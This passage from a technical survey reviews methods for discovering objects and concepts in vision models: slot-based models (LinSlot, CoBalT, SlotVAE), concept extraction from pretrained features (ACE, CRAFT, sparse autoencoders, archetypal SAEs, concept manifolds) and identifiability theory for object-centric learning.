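SysBinder cuts the features of an object into equal segments, although attributes may not divide up so evenly. Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LinSlot*, assume instead that a slot is a sum. If c₁, …, c_M are the blocks of an object, its slot should be close to

ŝ = f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + f_M(c_M) + b

where each f_j is a learned function and b is a constant vector. Each attribute can then affect every number in the slot, as long as its contribution adds to the others. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, only one set of blocks fits a given set of slots, apart from trivial changes.

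LinSlot finds the slots first, with slot attention, and then works out the blocks from each finished slot. This second stage, called block attention, projects the slot onto 192 learned directions. The blocks compete for these projections in the same way as slots compete for patches. Each block then updates itself from the projections it attends to and is replaced by a mixture of codebook vectors, as in SysBinder. The training loss has two terms:

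L = reconstruction error + λ Σ_i ‖s_i − ŝ_i‖

The second term penalises any difference between slot i and the sum rebuilt from its blocks, and λ sets its weight. Training starts with the slots alone and adds the blocks later.

The sum makes it possible to edit an object with arithmetic. When a red cylinder turns blue, the contributions of shape, size and position stay the same and cancel out, so the difference between the two slots is

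f_colour(blue) − f_colour(red)

Adding this "red to blue" direction to the slot of a red cube should give a blue cube.

Gandhi and colleagues tested this on existing slot models, using pairs of images that differ in one attribute of one object. They estimated the same direction from two different objects and measured the cosine similarity between the estimates, which would be 1 if the slots were exact sums. It was between 0.56 and 0.75 on the three CLEVR collections, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 for directions that belong to different attributes. The slots are therefore partly additive, but the two estimates still differ by an angle of 42 to 56 degrees. Even so, adding a direction changed the intended attribute in the decoded images. The comparison with different attributes is lenient, because the directions might tell colour apart from shape without distinguishing one colour from another.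 Comparing "red to blue" with "red to green" would test this.

The similarity was only 0.22 on the scanned objects of MOVi-C, compared with 0.10 for different attributes. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to slots that cover too much or too little of an object. Editing in this way also requires a pair of images that differ in only one attribute. Such pairs are easy to make in a simulator, which can render the same cylinder in red and in blue, but it would be hard to find photographs of two birds that differ only in whether their bellies are striped.

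On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, LinSlot had higher disentanglement, completeness and foreground ARI than slot attention, an improved SLATE and SysBinder. On CLEVR-Tex, its disentanglement and completeness matched those of the best method. Its informativeness was below the best on CLEVR-Hard and CLEVR-Tex, but a variant whose decoder reads the blocks directly made up the difference. LinSlot's scores also varied less between seeds than those of the earlier methods.

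In a test of LinSlot's training choices, the full model scored 0.97 for disentanglement, 0.73 for completeness and 0.96 for informativeness. LinSlot uses 8 or 16 blocks, and an attribute spread evenly over about two of them would have a completeness of 0.73. Training the slots and blocks together from the start lowered disentanglement to 0.85 and completeness to 0.60, but hardly changed informativeness.

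The results also cast some doubt on the comparison with ordinary slots, because their DCI scores treat every number in the vector as a separate unit. Gandhi and colleagues found that colour changes in slot attention on CLEVR-Easy occupy about five effective dimensions out of 64. A slot like this can represent colour in a few directions and still score badly, because those directions do not line up with individual numbers.

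### Codes for regions in photographs

The attribute scores for SysBinder and LinSlot and the tests of the Neural Concept Binder all come from variants of CLEVR. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoBalT, which uses a codebook on photographs but matches whole slots, rather than individual blocks, to it.

In CoBalT, two copies of a network, a teacher and a student, receive differently cropped and altered versions of the same image and divide each version into a few slots, usually four. CoBalT assigns each of the teacher's slots to the nearest codebook entry and trains the student to predict that entry for its matching slot. Each entry gradually moves towards the slots assigned to it. Training requires no decoder to reconstruct the image and no concept labels, although the network starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained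 on ImageNet.

One of the test collections, Waterbirds, contains images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The slots covered parts of birds' bodies and regions such as trees and water. The codes that Arefin and colleagues show include one for images with trees or bamboo behind the bird and another for images with water. In the photograph of the two birds, CoBalT would probably assign one code to the leaves and one or two to the birds' bodies.

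The codes are useful even without names. Most water birds in the training images appear on water, so a classifier can learn to recognise the water instead of the bird. CoBalT counters this by choosing a code at random, then a class, favouring classes that are rarer within that code, and then an image. The classifier is therefore trained on more of the unusual combinations, such as water birds on land. Accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.6%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.8%. The improvement shows that the codes track the background well enough to rebalance the images, but a code could do this without matching any concept that a person would name.

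These codes are much coarser than the attributes found in CLEVR scenes. CoBalT gives a whole region one code, so a striped brown belly cannot have one code for "striped" and another for "brown". Arefin and colleagues say their method assumes concepts occupy separate regions. They suspect this is why it helps less on coloured digits and on faces, where the colour of a digit or of someone's hair has no region of its own. They suggest dividing the slots into blocks, as SysBinder does, but do not try it.

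Blocks might not separate attributes so cleanly in photographs. The simulator behind CLEVR samples colour and shape independently, so storing them separately saves space. But a bird's species largely determines both its shape and its plumage. If every heron in a collection is grey, a single codebook entry for "grey heron" may be just as efficient as separate entries for the colour and the shape.

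### Adding a few labels

Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, make a similar point with apples, which are often red. They conclude that a model needs some labels to find the concepts that people use. Their model, SlotVAE, reserves a named segment of each slot for each attribute, such as shape or colour. It learns to reconstruct every image and, for a small share of them, to predict the labelled attributes too. These labels fix the meaning of each segment in advance, so nobody has to inspect clusters afterwards to find the one that means "red".

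They varied the share of labelled images among 70,000 CLEVR scenes. The table gives the accuracy for each attribute in per cent. The last row gives the scores for random guessing among CLEVR's three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials.

| Images with labels | Shape | Colour | Size | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (700 images) | 71.4 | 21.8 | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| 5% | 80.8 | 44.5 | 96.1 | 90.4 |
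| 15% | 84.1 | 78.7 | 97.4 | 94.1 |
| 100% | 93.1 | 91.4 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

With 1% of the images labelled (700 images, containing a few thousand objects), SlotVAE recognises size and material well and shape fairly well, but does little better than guessing on colour. Its average accuracy over these four attributes is 66.2%. The Neural Concept Binder averaged 88.6% on CLEVR with only 20 labelled examples. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that labels may be more useful for naming clusters a model has already found than for guiding its training from the start.

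Errors in single attributes add up when a rule combines them. Tiwari and colleagues gave SlotVAE's predictions to Popper, a program that searches for logical rules. Popper found the rule "contains a yellow sphere" with 1% of the labels. It needed more than 25% to find a rule about two objects, each with a given size, colour and shape. It found "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" with 75% of the labels, but not with 25%.

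The learned attributes also transfer unevenly between datasets. A model trained on plain CLEVR scenes, then trained further on the textured scenes of CLEVR-Tex, reached 91% accuracy for shape and 98.5% for size but only 22% for colour. In the opposite direction, accuracy was about 90% for all attributes.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried photographs of skin lesions. They trained models on one collection to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, then tested them on another without further training. With 1% of the labels, SlotVAE scored 74.7% on the new collection and a model based on DINOv2 scored 69.5%. Tiwari and colleagues present this as a strength of learning with slots, but SlotVAE led only with the smallest share of labels. With 15% of the labels, its accuracy on the new collection fell to 64.0%, below the DINOv2 model's 67.3%. On the original collection, the DINOv2 model was well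 ahead with 1% of the labels, scoring 81.5% against SlotVAE's 65.7%.

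## How are concepts extracted from the features of a pretrained network?

A model that divides images into slots and blocks has to learn the division. Encoders such as DINOv2 already distinguish many kinds of things, so another family of methods leaves a trained network unchanged and decomposes the vectors it computes. These methods pass many images through the network, collect the vectors from one layer and look for a shared set of components that accounts for all of them. They can find only what the network computes, so the components describe the network as well as the images. If a classifier's vectors for striped birds contain a strong "branch" component, the classifier may be relying on the branch.

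### Cutting images into segments and clustering them

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which looks for the concepts that a classifier uses to recognise one class, such as "police van":

1. Take 50 images of the class and cut each of them three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments. The different sizes are meant to capture objects, parts and textures.
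2. Resize every segment to the classifier's input size, fill the remaining area with grey, and record the activations in a late layer.
3. Group the activations into 25 clusters with k-means. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and drop clusters that are very small or come from only a few images.
4. Rank the remaining clusters by their importance to the classifier.

The ranking uses a score called TCAV. As Yeh and colleagues explain, computing it starts with a linear classifier that separates the activations of a concept's examples from those of other images. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction. The score is the share of a class's images for which a tiny step in that direction raises the network's output for the class. If a step in the "striped" direction raises the "zebra" output for 45 of 50 zebra images, the score is 0.9. A concept counts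 as relevant only if its score differs significantly from the scores of random sets of images.

Step 3 keeps at most 1,000 of the roughly 7,250 segments that fifty images yield. The resulting concepts are coherent. Participants who had to pick the odd one out of six images were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. The concepts also affect the classifier's predictions. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important concepts, the classifier misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. Some concepts were surprising, such as players' jerseys, which were the most important concept for "basketball" and appeared in 48 of the 50 training images that the researchers inspected.

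ACE sometimes returns near-duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network distinguishes these surfaces or the clustering has split one concept into several.

ACE also needs a classifier and images that people have sorted into classes. *SegDiscover* (Huang, Chen and Rudin, 2022) needs neither. It cuts images into regions of similar pixels and merges tiny or ragged pieces into neighbours of similar hue. A self-supervised encoder then computes a vector for each piece. K-means sorts the vectors into 200 small clusters, and a second algorithm joins these into 27, the number of categories in the COCO-Stuff collection. A segmentation network then learns to predict the cluster labels from whole images. The context of the whole image helps the network correct clustering errors, such as a piece of wall grouped with the sky.

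On COCO-Stuff, SegDiscover reached a mean IoU of 14.3, compared with 11.8 for the best earlier method. Without the segmentation network it reached 11.6, so the improvement depended on that final step. An encoder trained on class labels gave 10.1. SegDiscover also found separate clusters for faces and skiers, which the annotators both labelled "person". Huang and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it can lower the score, because two clusters for people leave 25 clusters for the other 26 categories.

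Clusters of this kind can also form part of a classifier. *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCMNet, a classifier trained with class labels rather than a method for explaining an existing network. It finds parts using most of PDiscoNet's constraints, plus a loss that pulls each part's vectors towards a learned centre and keeps the centres of different parts apart. Within each bird species, it then clusters the vectors of each part and stores the cluster centres as concepts, about 15 per species. A sparse linear layer predicts a new bird's species from the similarity between its parts and these concepts.

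With a ResNet-50 network, PCMNet classified 84.7% of birds correctly, compared with 82.0% for PIP-Net, an earlier classifier that explains its decisions with small patches. Alehdaghi and colleagues also measured how far the prediction weakened when they removed the most influential concepts. Removing one concept gave a drop of 55.1 for PCMNet and 9.4 for PIP-Net, and removing five gave drops of 89.9 and 89.8. The two models therefore depend about equally on their top five concepts, but PCMNet relies more on the first.

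Each PCMNet concept belongs to one species, so two species with red heads have separate "red head" concepts. The classifier also receives features from outside the discovered parts, so the concepts do not account for the whole decision.

### Factorising activations

K-means puts each segment into exactly one cluster, so a piece of striped belly is either "striped" or "belly". *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) replaces the clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows a piece to contain several concepts in different amounts. It collects images the classifier assigns to one class, correctly or not, and enlarges random crops to full size, which avoids ACE's grey filling. The activations of the crops form the rows of a matrix A, which CRAFT factorises as A ≈ UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. For a new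 image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and solves only for the amounts.

The choice of layer matters because a classifier's late layers, which have to separate classes, tend to blend the different things that appear in images of one class. If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations from an earlier layer to split it into finer concepts. Fel and colleagues showed people a crop with the original group of crops and a finer group, and about 75% of the answers favoured the finer group.

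To measure each concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1 and records how the classifier's output varies. A concept's score, the total Sobol index, is the share of that variance that would remain if every other concept stayed fixed. In one example, a classifier labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT traces the mistake to two concepts, one resembling dirt and the other resembling ski trousers, which people often wear when shoveling snow.

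CRAFT's explanations also helped participants predict a classifier's answers on new photographs of huskies and wolves. Their accuracy was 1.53 times that of people without explanations, compared with 1.15 times for ACE. On fossil leaves the figures were 1.15 for CRAFT and 1.05 for ACE. On two kinds of fox they were 0.87 and 0.78, so people predicted less accurately with either method than with no explanation.

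### Sparse autoencoders on patch features

CRAFT usually analyses one class at a time and needs activations without negative values, but a vision transformer's patch features include them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) accepts negative values and can learn one dictionary from hundreds of millions of patch features. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats all these methods as ways to rebuild a matrix of activations A from the product of weights Z and a dictionary D. In k-means, each row of Z has a single 1 and is otherwise 0. In NMF, neither Z nor D has negative entries. In an SAE, a small network computes Z, and each row has only a few non-zero entries.

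An SAE processes a patch feature x as follows:

1. The encoder computes one score per latent, h = W_enc x + b.
2. Top-K selection keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to 0. The result is z.
3. The decoder adds up the dictionary vectors, weighted by z, so x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce ‖x − x̂‖².

Other versions set negative scores to 0 instead of keeping only the K largest scores, and add a penalty λ(z₁ + z₂ + …) to the loss to keep the remaining scores few and small.

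The dictionary usually has many more vectors than the patch feature has numbers. For DINOv2, whose features have 768 numbers, Fel and colleagues generally trained dictionaries of 3,840 vectors. That many vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another, but they interfere little as long as only a few are active on any patch. Training made 50 passes through ImageNet, each supplying over 250 million patch features.

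Suppose patch features have only four numbers, and the patch over the left bird's belly has the feature x = (1.9, 2.3, 1.6, 1.2). The dictionary has five vectors of length 1, and K is 2. To keep the example simple, the encoder scores each latent by taking the dot product of x and its dictionary vector. The names are labels a person might add later.

| Latent | Dictionary vector | Score | After top-2 selection |
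|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Belly | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Leaf | (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0) | 0.56 | 0 |
| Wing | (0, 0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.42 | 0 |
| Sky | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0 |

The decoder computes 2.98 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 2.00 × (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6), which is about (1.79, 2.38, 1.60, 1.20). The squared error is 0.02, while the squared length of x is 12.9, so two dictionary vectors reconstruct the patch almost exactly. If the same "stripes" latent also fires on a zebra in another photograph, it is a candidate for the concept "striped".

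### Splitting, absorption and merging

The objective does not always lead to such a tidy answer. With K = 1, the SAE in the example could keep only "stripes", which would raise the squared error to about 4. A single dictionary vector pointing between stripes and belly, but closer to stripes, would rebuild the patch with one latent. This vector would also lower the penalty version of the loss. Stripes and belly have scores of about 3 and 2, which together add 5λ to the loss, while the combined vector needs a score of only √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, which adds 3.6λ. Sparsity therefore encourages the SAE to learn a separate latent for any combination that is common enough.

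This can lead to merging, in which one latent stands for two concepts that usually occur together. If every striped thing in a collection is a bird's belly, nothing in training pushes the SAE to learn separate latents for stripes and bellies. The merged latent will look like a stripe detector in every example image. But if a new image shows a bird with a striped wing, the latent will probably fire on the wing too and add some "belly" to the reconstruction.

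Absorption can occur if the collection also contains zebras and tigers, so that the SAE does learn a general "striped" latent. It may still learn a special latent for striped bellies, whose vector already includes the stripe direction. On the two birds, the special latent then represents the stripes by itself, and the "striped" latent stays at 0. Somebody who searches for striped animals with the "striped" latent would find zebras but miss these birds.

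Splitting spreads one concept over several latents. The two latents in the example split "striped belly" for a birdwatcher who regards it as a single field mark. This does little harm, because both fire and their combination identifies the mark. Splitting is more of a problem if "striped" breaks up into latents for broad bars, fine bars and bars in shadow, because no single latent then indicates whether a bird is striped. ACE's three kinds of ocean resemble this second case. A larger dictionary leaves more room for splitting and absorption, while a smaller one makes merging more likely.

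### Tying the dictionary to the data

An ordinary SAE also learns a different dictionary from one training run to the next. When Fel and colleagues trained top-K SAEs on DINOv2 with different seeds and paired up the most similar dictionary vectors, the average cosine similarity was only 0.54. Nothing in the loss requires a dictionary vector to resemble any real patch, so very different dictionaries can reconstruct the features about equally well.

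Archetypal SAEs require every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real data points:

D = WC, where each row of W has no negative entry and adds up to 1

Ideally, C would contain every patch feature, but there are far too many, so Fel and colleagues use 32,000 cluster centres found by k-means. A relaxed version, D = WC + Λ, adds a small, bounded correction Λ so that the vectors can move slightly outside the range of the averages. The constraint should make training more stable because it keeps the dictionary among the same data points in every run, while an unconstrained vector may drift away from the data.

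On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the similarity between runs to 0.93 and explained almost as much of the variation in the features as the top-K SAE (89.3% against 89.5%). The constraint may not be the only reason for the higher similarity. In the code that Fel and colleagues print, every run starts with the first cluster centres as its dictionary, so runs that share one set of centres also share a starting point.

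Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects, such as different gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 kinds, and checked whether each kind had its own latent. With DINOv2 features, the relaxed version was right about whether an object was present 94% of the time, and the top-K SAE 81%. A latent that never fired would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the number of kinds, so 81% is a weak result. They also set the number of latents to the true number of kinds, which is unknown for ordinary photographs.

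Of 16,000 latents found in DINOv2 this way, one activates on the shadows of dogs, another on the edges of petals, and a third on barbers but not their customers. These examples are hand-picked, but an annotator would be unlikely to list such concepts.

### Classifying unfamiliar images and steering generators

If latents capture general concepts, they might help a classifier recognise familiar things in unfamiliar kinds of picture. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, using SAEs trained on one summary vector per image instead of patch features. They trained linear classifiers on either the original vectors or the latents from ImageNet images, then tested them on datasets with the same classes but different kinds of image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

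| Input to the classifier | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 latents | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP latents | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet latents | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

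Latents generalise better than the original vectors in only 5 of the 12 comparisons on shifted data, although Olson and colleagues conclude that latents are better at generalising. The clearest gain is 3.6 points for DINOv2 on difficult photographs, and the largest loss is 8.8 points for the same model on artworks. ResNet's latents do worse than its original vectors in every comparison. Olson and colleagues attribute this to ResNet's training on ImageNet alone, which may have left its features too specialised.

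They also looked for latents that fire on whole families of ImageNet classes. In DINOv2, they found latents for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. Across all layers, 479 latents, or about one in a thousand, covered almost every class in some broader category, compared with 6 random directions and none of the original units.

Steering means changing a latent to see whether the output changes in line with the latent's label. Olson and colleagues did this with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. Their SAE works on the text encoder, so its latents describe the prompt rather than regions of an image. They increased one latent, generated images with and without the change, and asked a multimodal model which attribute differed. The answers included "elderly", "sunglasses" and "anime".

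A check of these labels used CLIP to measure how well the images matched the prompts. Steered images had a similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the prompt with the attribute added. This increase is statistically reliable but small. Steering also reduced similarity to the original prompt from 0.264 to 0.216, a drop four times as large as the increase. The reported figures do not include the similarity between unsteered images and the extended prompt, so part of the increase might come from the extra word. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, steering was harder and many latents had no clear meaning.

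### Are concepts directions?

SAEs, CRAFT and TCAV all treat a concept as a direction in the network's feature space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. According to *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), each coherent concept has its own direction, and a feature vector is a weighted sum of such directions. Making the belly in the worked example more strongly striped would then mean adding more of the stripe vector and leaving the rest unchanged. The evidence for this hypothesis comes partly from linear classifiers, which can detect many concepts from a network's activations, and partly from steering.

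Some concepts vary in ways that a single direction cannot represent. Hue, for example, runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, which suggests a ring. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that many concepts form curved sets, called manifolds. They found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week on a cycle and colours on a curved surface organised by hue and lightness. Moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model uses the shape. They did not run this experiment on a vision network, but they cite earlier evidence of smooth spatial structure in vision models.

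They replace the sum of directions with a sum of points, one from each manifold that is present:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

mᵢ is a position on manifold i, such as a particular hue, and fᵢ maps it into the feature space. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

An SAE can represent a ring, such as the ring of hues, in two ways. A small group of latents can span the plane that contains the ring and fire together on every hue, with the ratios of their activations encoding the hue. Alternatively, each latent can cover one stretch of the ring, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. For example, twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart could stand for rust-red, orange-brown and so on. If only one latent may fire at a time, a hue can lie up to 15 degrees from the nearest latent's direction, giving an error of up to 26% of the feature's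 length. If two neighbouring latents may fire, they can reconstruct any hue exactly.

In experiments on artificial data with known manifolds, an SAE with 512 latents represented the manifolds most compactly when about four latents were active. With fewer, the manifolds broke up across unrelated latents, and with more, many redundant latents shared each point. Bhalla and colleagues also prove that a compact group of latents will represent a manifold if the reconstruction is good enough and the dictionary vectors are sufficiently different from one another. For a manifold in a plane, the cosine similarity between any two vectors must be below one third. The SAEs that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2 have values from 0.56 to 0.97, so the proof does not apply to them, though they may still capture curved concepts.

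Tiling would explain some of the faults of SAEs. If each latent covers only a stretch of the ring, an SAE has to split a colour into a dozen shades. Steering with one latent could fail because it pushes the feature off the ring. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that different runs may tile the same manifold differently, which would make the dictionaries look unstable. Differences in tiling cannot fully explain the instability for rings like the one in the example, because shifting all twelve vectors by 15 degrees would still leave a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the matched pairs, far above the 0.54 measured on DINOv2.

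If concepts are curved, inspecting latents one at a time will miss them. Bhalla and colleagues instead search for groups of latents that tend to fire together or to exclude each other, using a physics model of interacting magnets. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds. They regard this as a stopgap until there is a better way to extract features, because latents that respond to several unrelated things make the groups unreliable.

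## Can unsupervised learning be guaranteed to find the true parts and concepts?

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same features from different seeds can learn quite different dictionaries. More images could resolve the difference only if the model is identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions leave a single solution, up to trivial changes such as reordering the units. Non-negative factorisation is identifiable for some collections of images but not for others, and the best-known result for models in general is negative.

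### Why more images may not help

Suppose a simulator draws a bird from two independent numbers, its stripe contrast z₁ and its body size z₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so turning the axes by 45 degrees does not change it. The turned coordinates are

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

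Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new numbers are also independent and standard normal. A second simulator could sample u₁ and u₂, compute z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and draw the same bird. Both simulators produce every image with the same probability, so you could not tell from any number of images which one made them. But making the bird one unit larger raises u₁ and u₂ by 0.71 each, so neither represents size alone.

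Rotating a network's units also leaves its reconstruction error unchanged, as the first section showed. Requiring the units to be statistically independent does not always remove this ambiguity, as in the Gaussian example.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is not limited to Gaussian distributions. For any two or more independent factors z whose distribution has a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j at almost every point, so every new factor depends on every old one. A method given only images must give the same answer whether z or f(z) produced them, so it is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

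For factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, one such f converts each factor to a standard normal number, rotates the pair and converts it back. A bird's values of 0.50 and 0.84 become (0, 1), then (0.71, 0.71), and finally 0.76 and 0.76.

With enough labelled examples, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier becomes reliable. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that unlimited unlabelled images do not do the same for unsupervised learning. The theorem shows that a method needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and that the images have to suit that preference. A method can still succeed on real images, which may have structure that it can exploit.

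Tiwari and colleagues cite this result as a reason to use labels, and one of their experiments shows that labels and built-in structure can substitute for each other. When 1% of their skin-lesion images had labels, their model diagnosed 49.5% of lesions correctly with one slot and 67.7% with two, one for the lesion and one for the surrounding skin. When 75% had labels, it did better with one slot (90.0%) than with two (76.5%).

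### Twelve thousand training runs

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the preferences of existing methods were good enough in practice. They compared six variants of the variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a few noisy numbers and penalises codes that stray from a simple distribution. The variants differ in how they push these numbers towards independence. The researchers trained each variant with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven collections of simple images, producing 12,600 models. They then scored the models on six measures of how well they separated the true factors.

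On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, runs with a poor setting often scored higher than runs with a good one.

Someone without labels needs another way to recognise the lucky runs. The researchers found no clear link between the scores and quantities that require no labels, such as the reconstruction error. They also tried choosing settings on a collection with labels and reusing them on another collection. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly picked model. Chance alone would give about 50%.

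| | Same images, new seed | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7 | 59.3 |
| Different measure | 62.6 | 54.9 |

These models describe a whole image with ten numbers and have no slots, so the figures do not carry over directly to slot attention or sparse autoencoders, but the difficulty of choosing settings without labels does. For example, MPAE's ARI drops sharply after a small change to its shape penalties.

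### Conditions that separate objects

The impossibility theorem allows any simulator at all. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, escape it by restricting how a scene turns into pixels. A scene consists of K slots z₁, …, z_K, one per object, and a smooth, invertible function renders them as the image x = f(z). The slots may depend on one another statistically, so birds may usually sit on branches, as long as every combination of slot values is possible. The function f must meet two conditions:

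- Compositionality: let I_k be the set of pixels that respond to a small change in slot k, those with ∂fₙ/∂z_k ≠ 0. For any two slots, I_k ∩ I_j = ∅. No pixel may respond to both the left bird and the right bird.
- Irreducibility: for every division of I_k into two sets of pixels S₁ and S₂, rank J(S₁ ∪ S₂) < rank J(S₁) + rank J(S₂). Here J(S) is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in S with respect to the slot, and its rank counts how many independent numbers those pixels depend on. Any two portions of one bird must share information.

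Suppose three numbers describe a bird: its position, the tint of its head and the tint of its body. The head pixels depend on the position and the head tint, and the body pixels depend on the position and the body tint. Together they depend on three numbers, fewer than 2 + 2, because they share the position. If the head and the body had separate positions, the ranks would be 2, 2 and 4, and the theory would count them as two objects.

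By the theorem, if an autoencoder reconstructs every scene exactly, has a compositional decoder and uses as many numbers as the true scene, each of its slots must be an invertible function of exactly one true slot. For example, a model that put both birds' heads in one slot and both bodies in the other would need two positions and two tints in each slot. That makes eight numbers, and only six are available.

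This argument fails if the slots have more capacity than the scene requires. With four numbers per slot, the division into heads and bodies would reconstruct every scene, and no pixel would respond to two slots. Successful slot models usually do have spare capacity, so the theorem does not apply to them as it stands. Brady and colleagues nevertheless found its two conditions informative when they trained slot attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder on images of two to four flat shapes. Runs with lower reconstruction error and fewer pixels shared between slots tended to recover the true slots better.

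Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, relax the rule about shared pixels. They require only that the image be a sum of separate pictures, one per object:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K)

Two birds may then affect the same pixel if their contributions are added together. But the pictures must be sufficiently nonlinear, meaning that at every scene, all their first derivatives and all the second derivatives within each object must be linearly independent. Two birds with three numbers each have 6 first derivatives and 12 such second derivatives, so the condition requires 18 independent patterns of change across the pixels.

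A linear renderer x = Az shows why the condition is necessary. For any invertible V, a model with matrix AV and latents V⁻¹z produces the same images, even if V mixes the latents of different birds.

If the true renderer and the learned decoder are both additive, exact reconstruction separates the objects in the neighbourhood of each scene. Separating them across the whole collection also requires that each object's picture determine the values in its slot, and that any training scene can be changed gradually into any other without leaving the range of the training scenes. The learned pictures can then differ from the true ones only by constant images that sum to zero. The same ambiguity let the still torso of Donoho and Stodden's stick figure leak into the limbs.

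On images of two balls whose positions depended on each other, an additive decoder scored 99.9 out of 100 for recovering the positions, compared with 78.1 for an unrestricted decoder. Both had very small reconstruction errors.

An additive decoder can also generate some combinations of objects that were absent from training. Lachapelle and colleagues left out every training image with both balls in the upper half, and the decoder could still draw such images. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) shows that the slots can be identified on the combinations that training covers, but extending this to all other combinations requires further constraints on the autoencoder.

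### Allowing objects to interact

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, derive both sets of conditions from one principle, that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. They measure complexity with derivatives. Two slots have no interaction if they never affect the same pixel. They have at most first-order interaction if, for every number zᵢ in one slot and zⱼ in the other,

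∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0

and at most second-order interaction if all third derivatives that involve both slots are zero. The principle requires a level n such that different slots interact at most to order n, while no slot can be cut into two pieces that do the same. With n = 0 this gives the compositional and irreducible scenes of 2023, and with n = 1 it covers the additive ones. The new theorem reaches n = 2, under further technical assumptions, and its proof for higher orders remains a conjecture.

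Second-order interaction lets numbers from two slots multiply each other, but the multiplier for each pixel must be the same in every scene. The left bird's shadow can therefore dim the right bird in proportion to its brightness, but only if the shadow stays in one place. The table shows which situations the rules on object interaction allow.

| In the photograph | Compositional | Additive | Second-order |
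|---|---|---|---|
| The birds sit apart and cast no shadows | yes | yes | yes |
| A pond adds a faint reflection of a bird to its own colour | no | yes | yes |
| One bird's shadow dims the other, and neither moves | no | no | yes |
| The same shadow, with birds that move | no | no | no |
| One bird partly hides the other | no | no | no |

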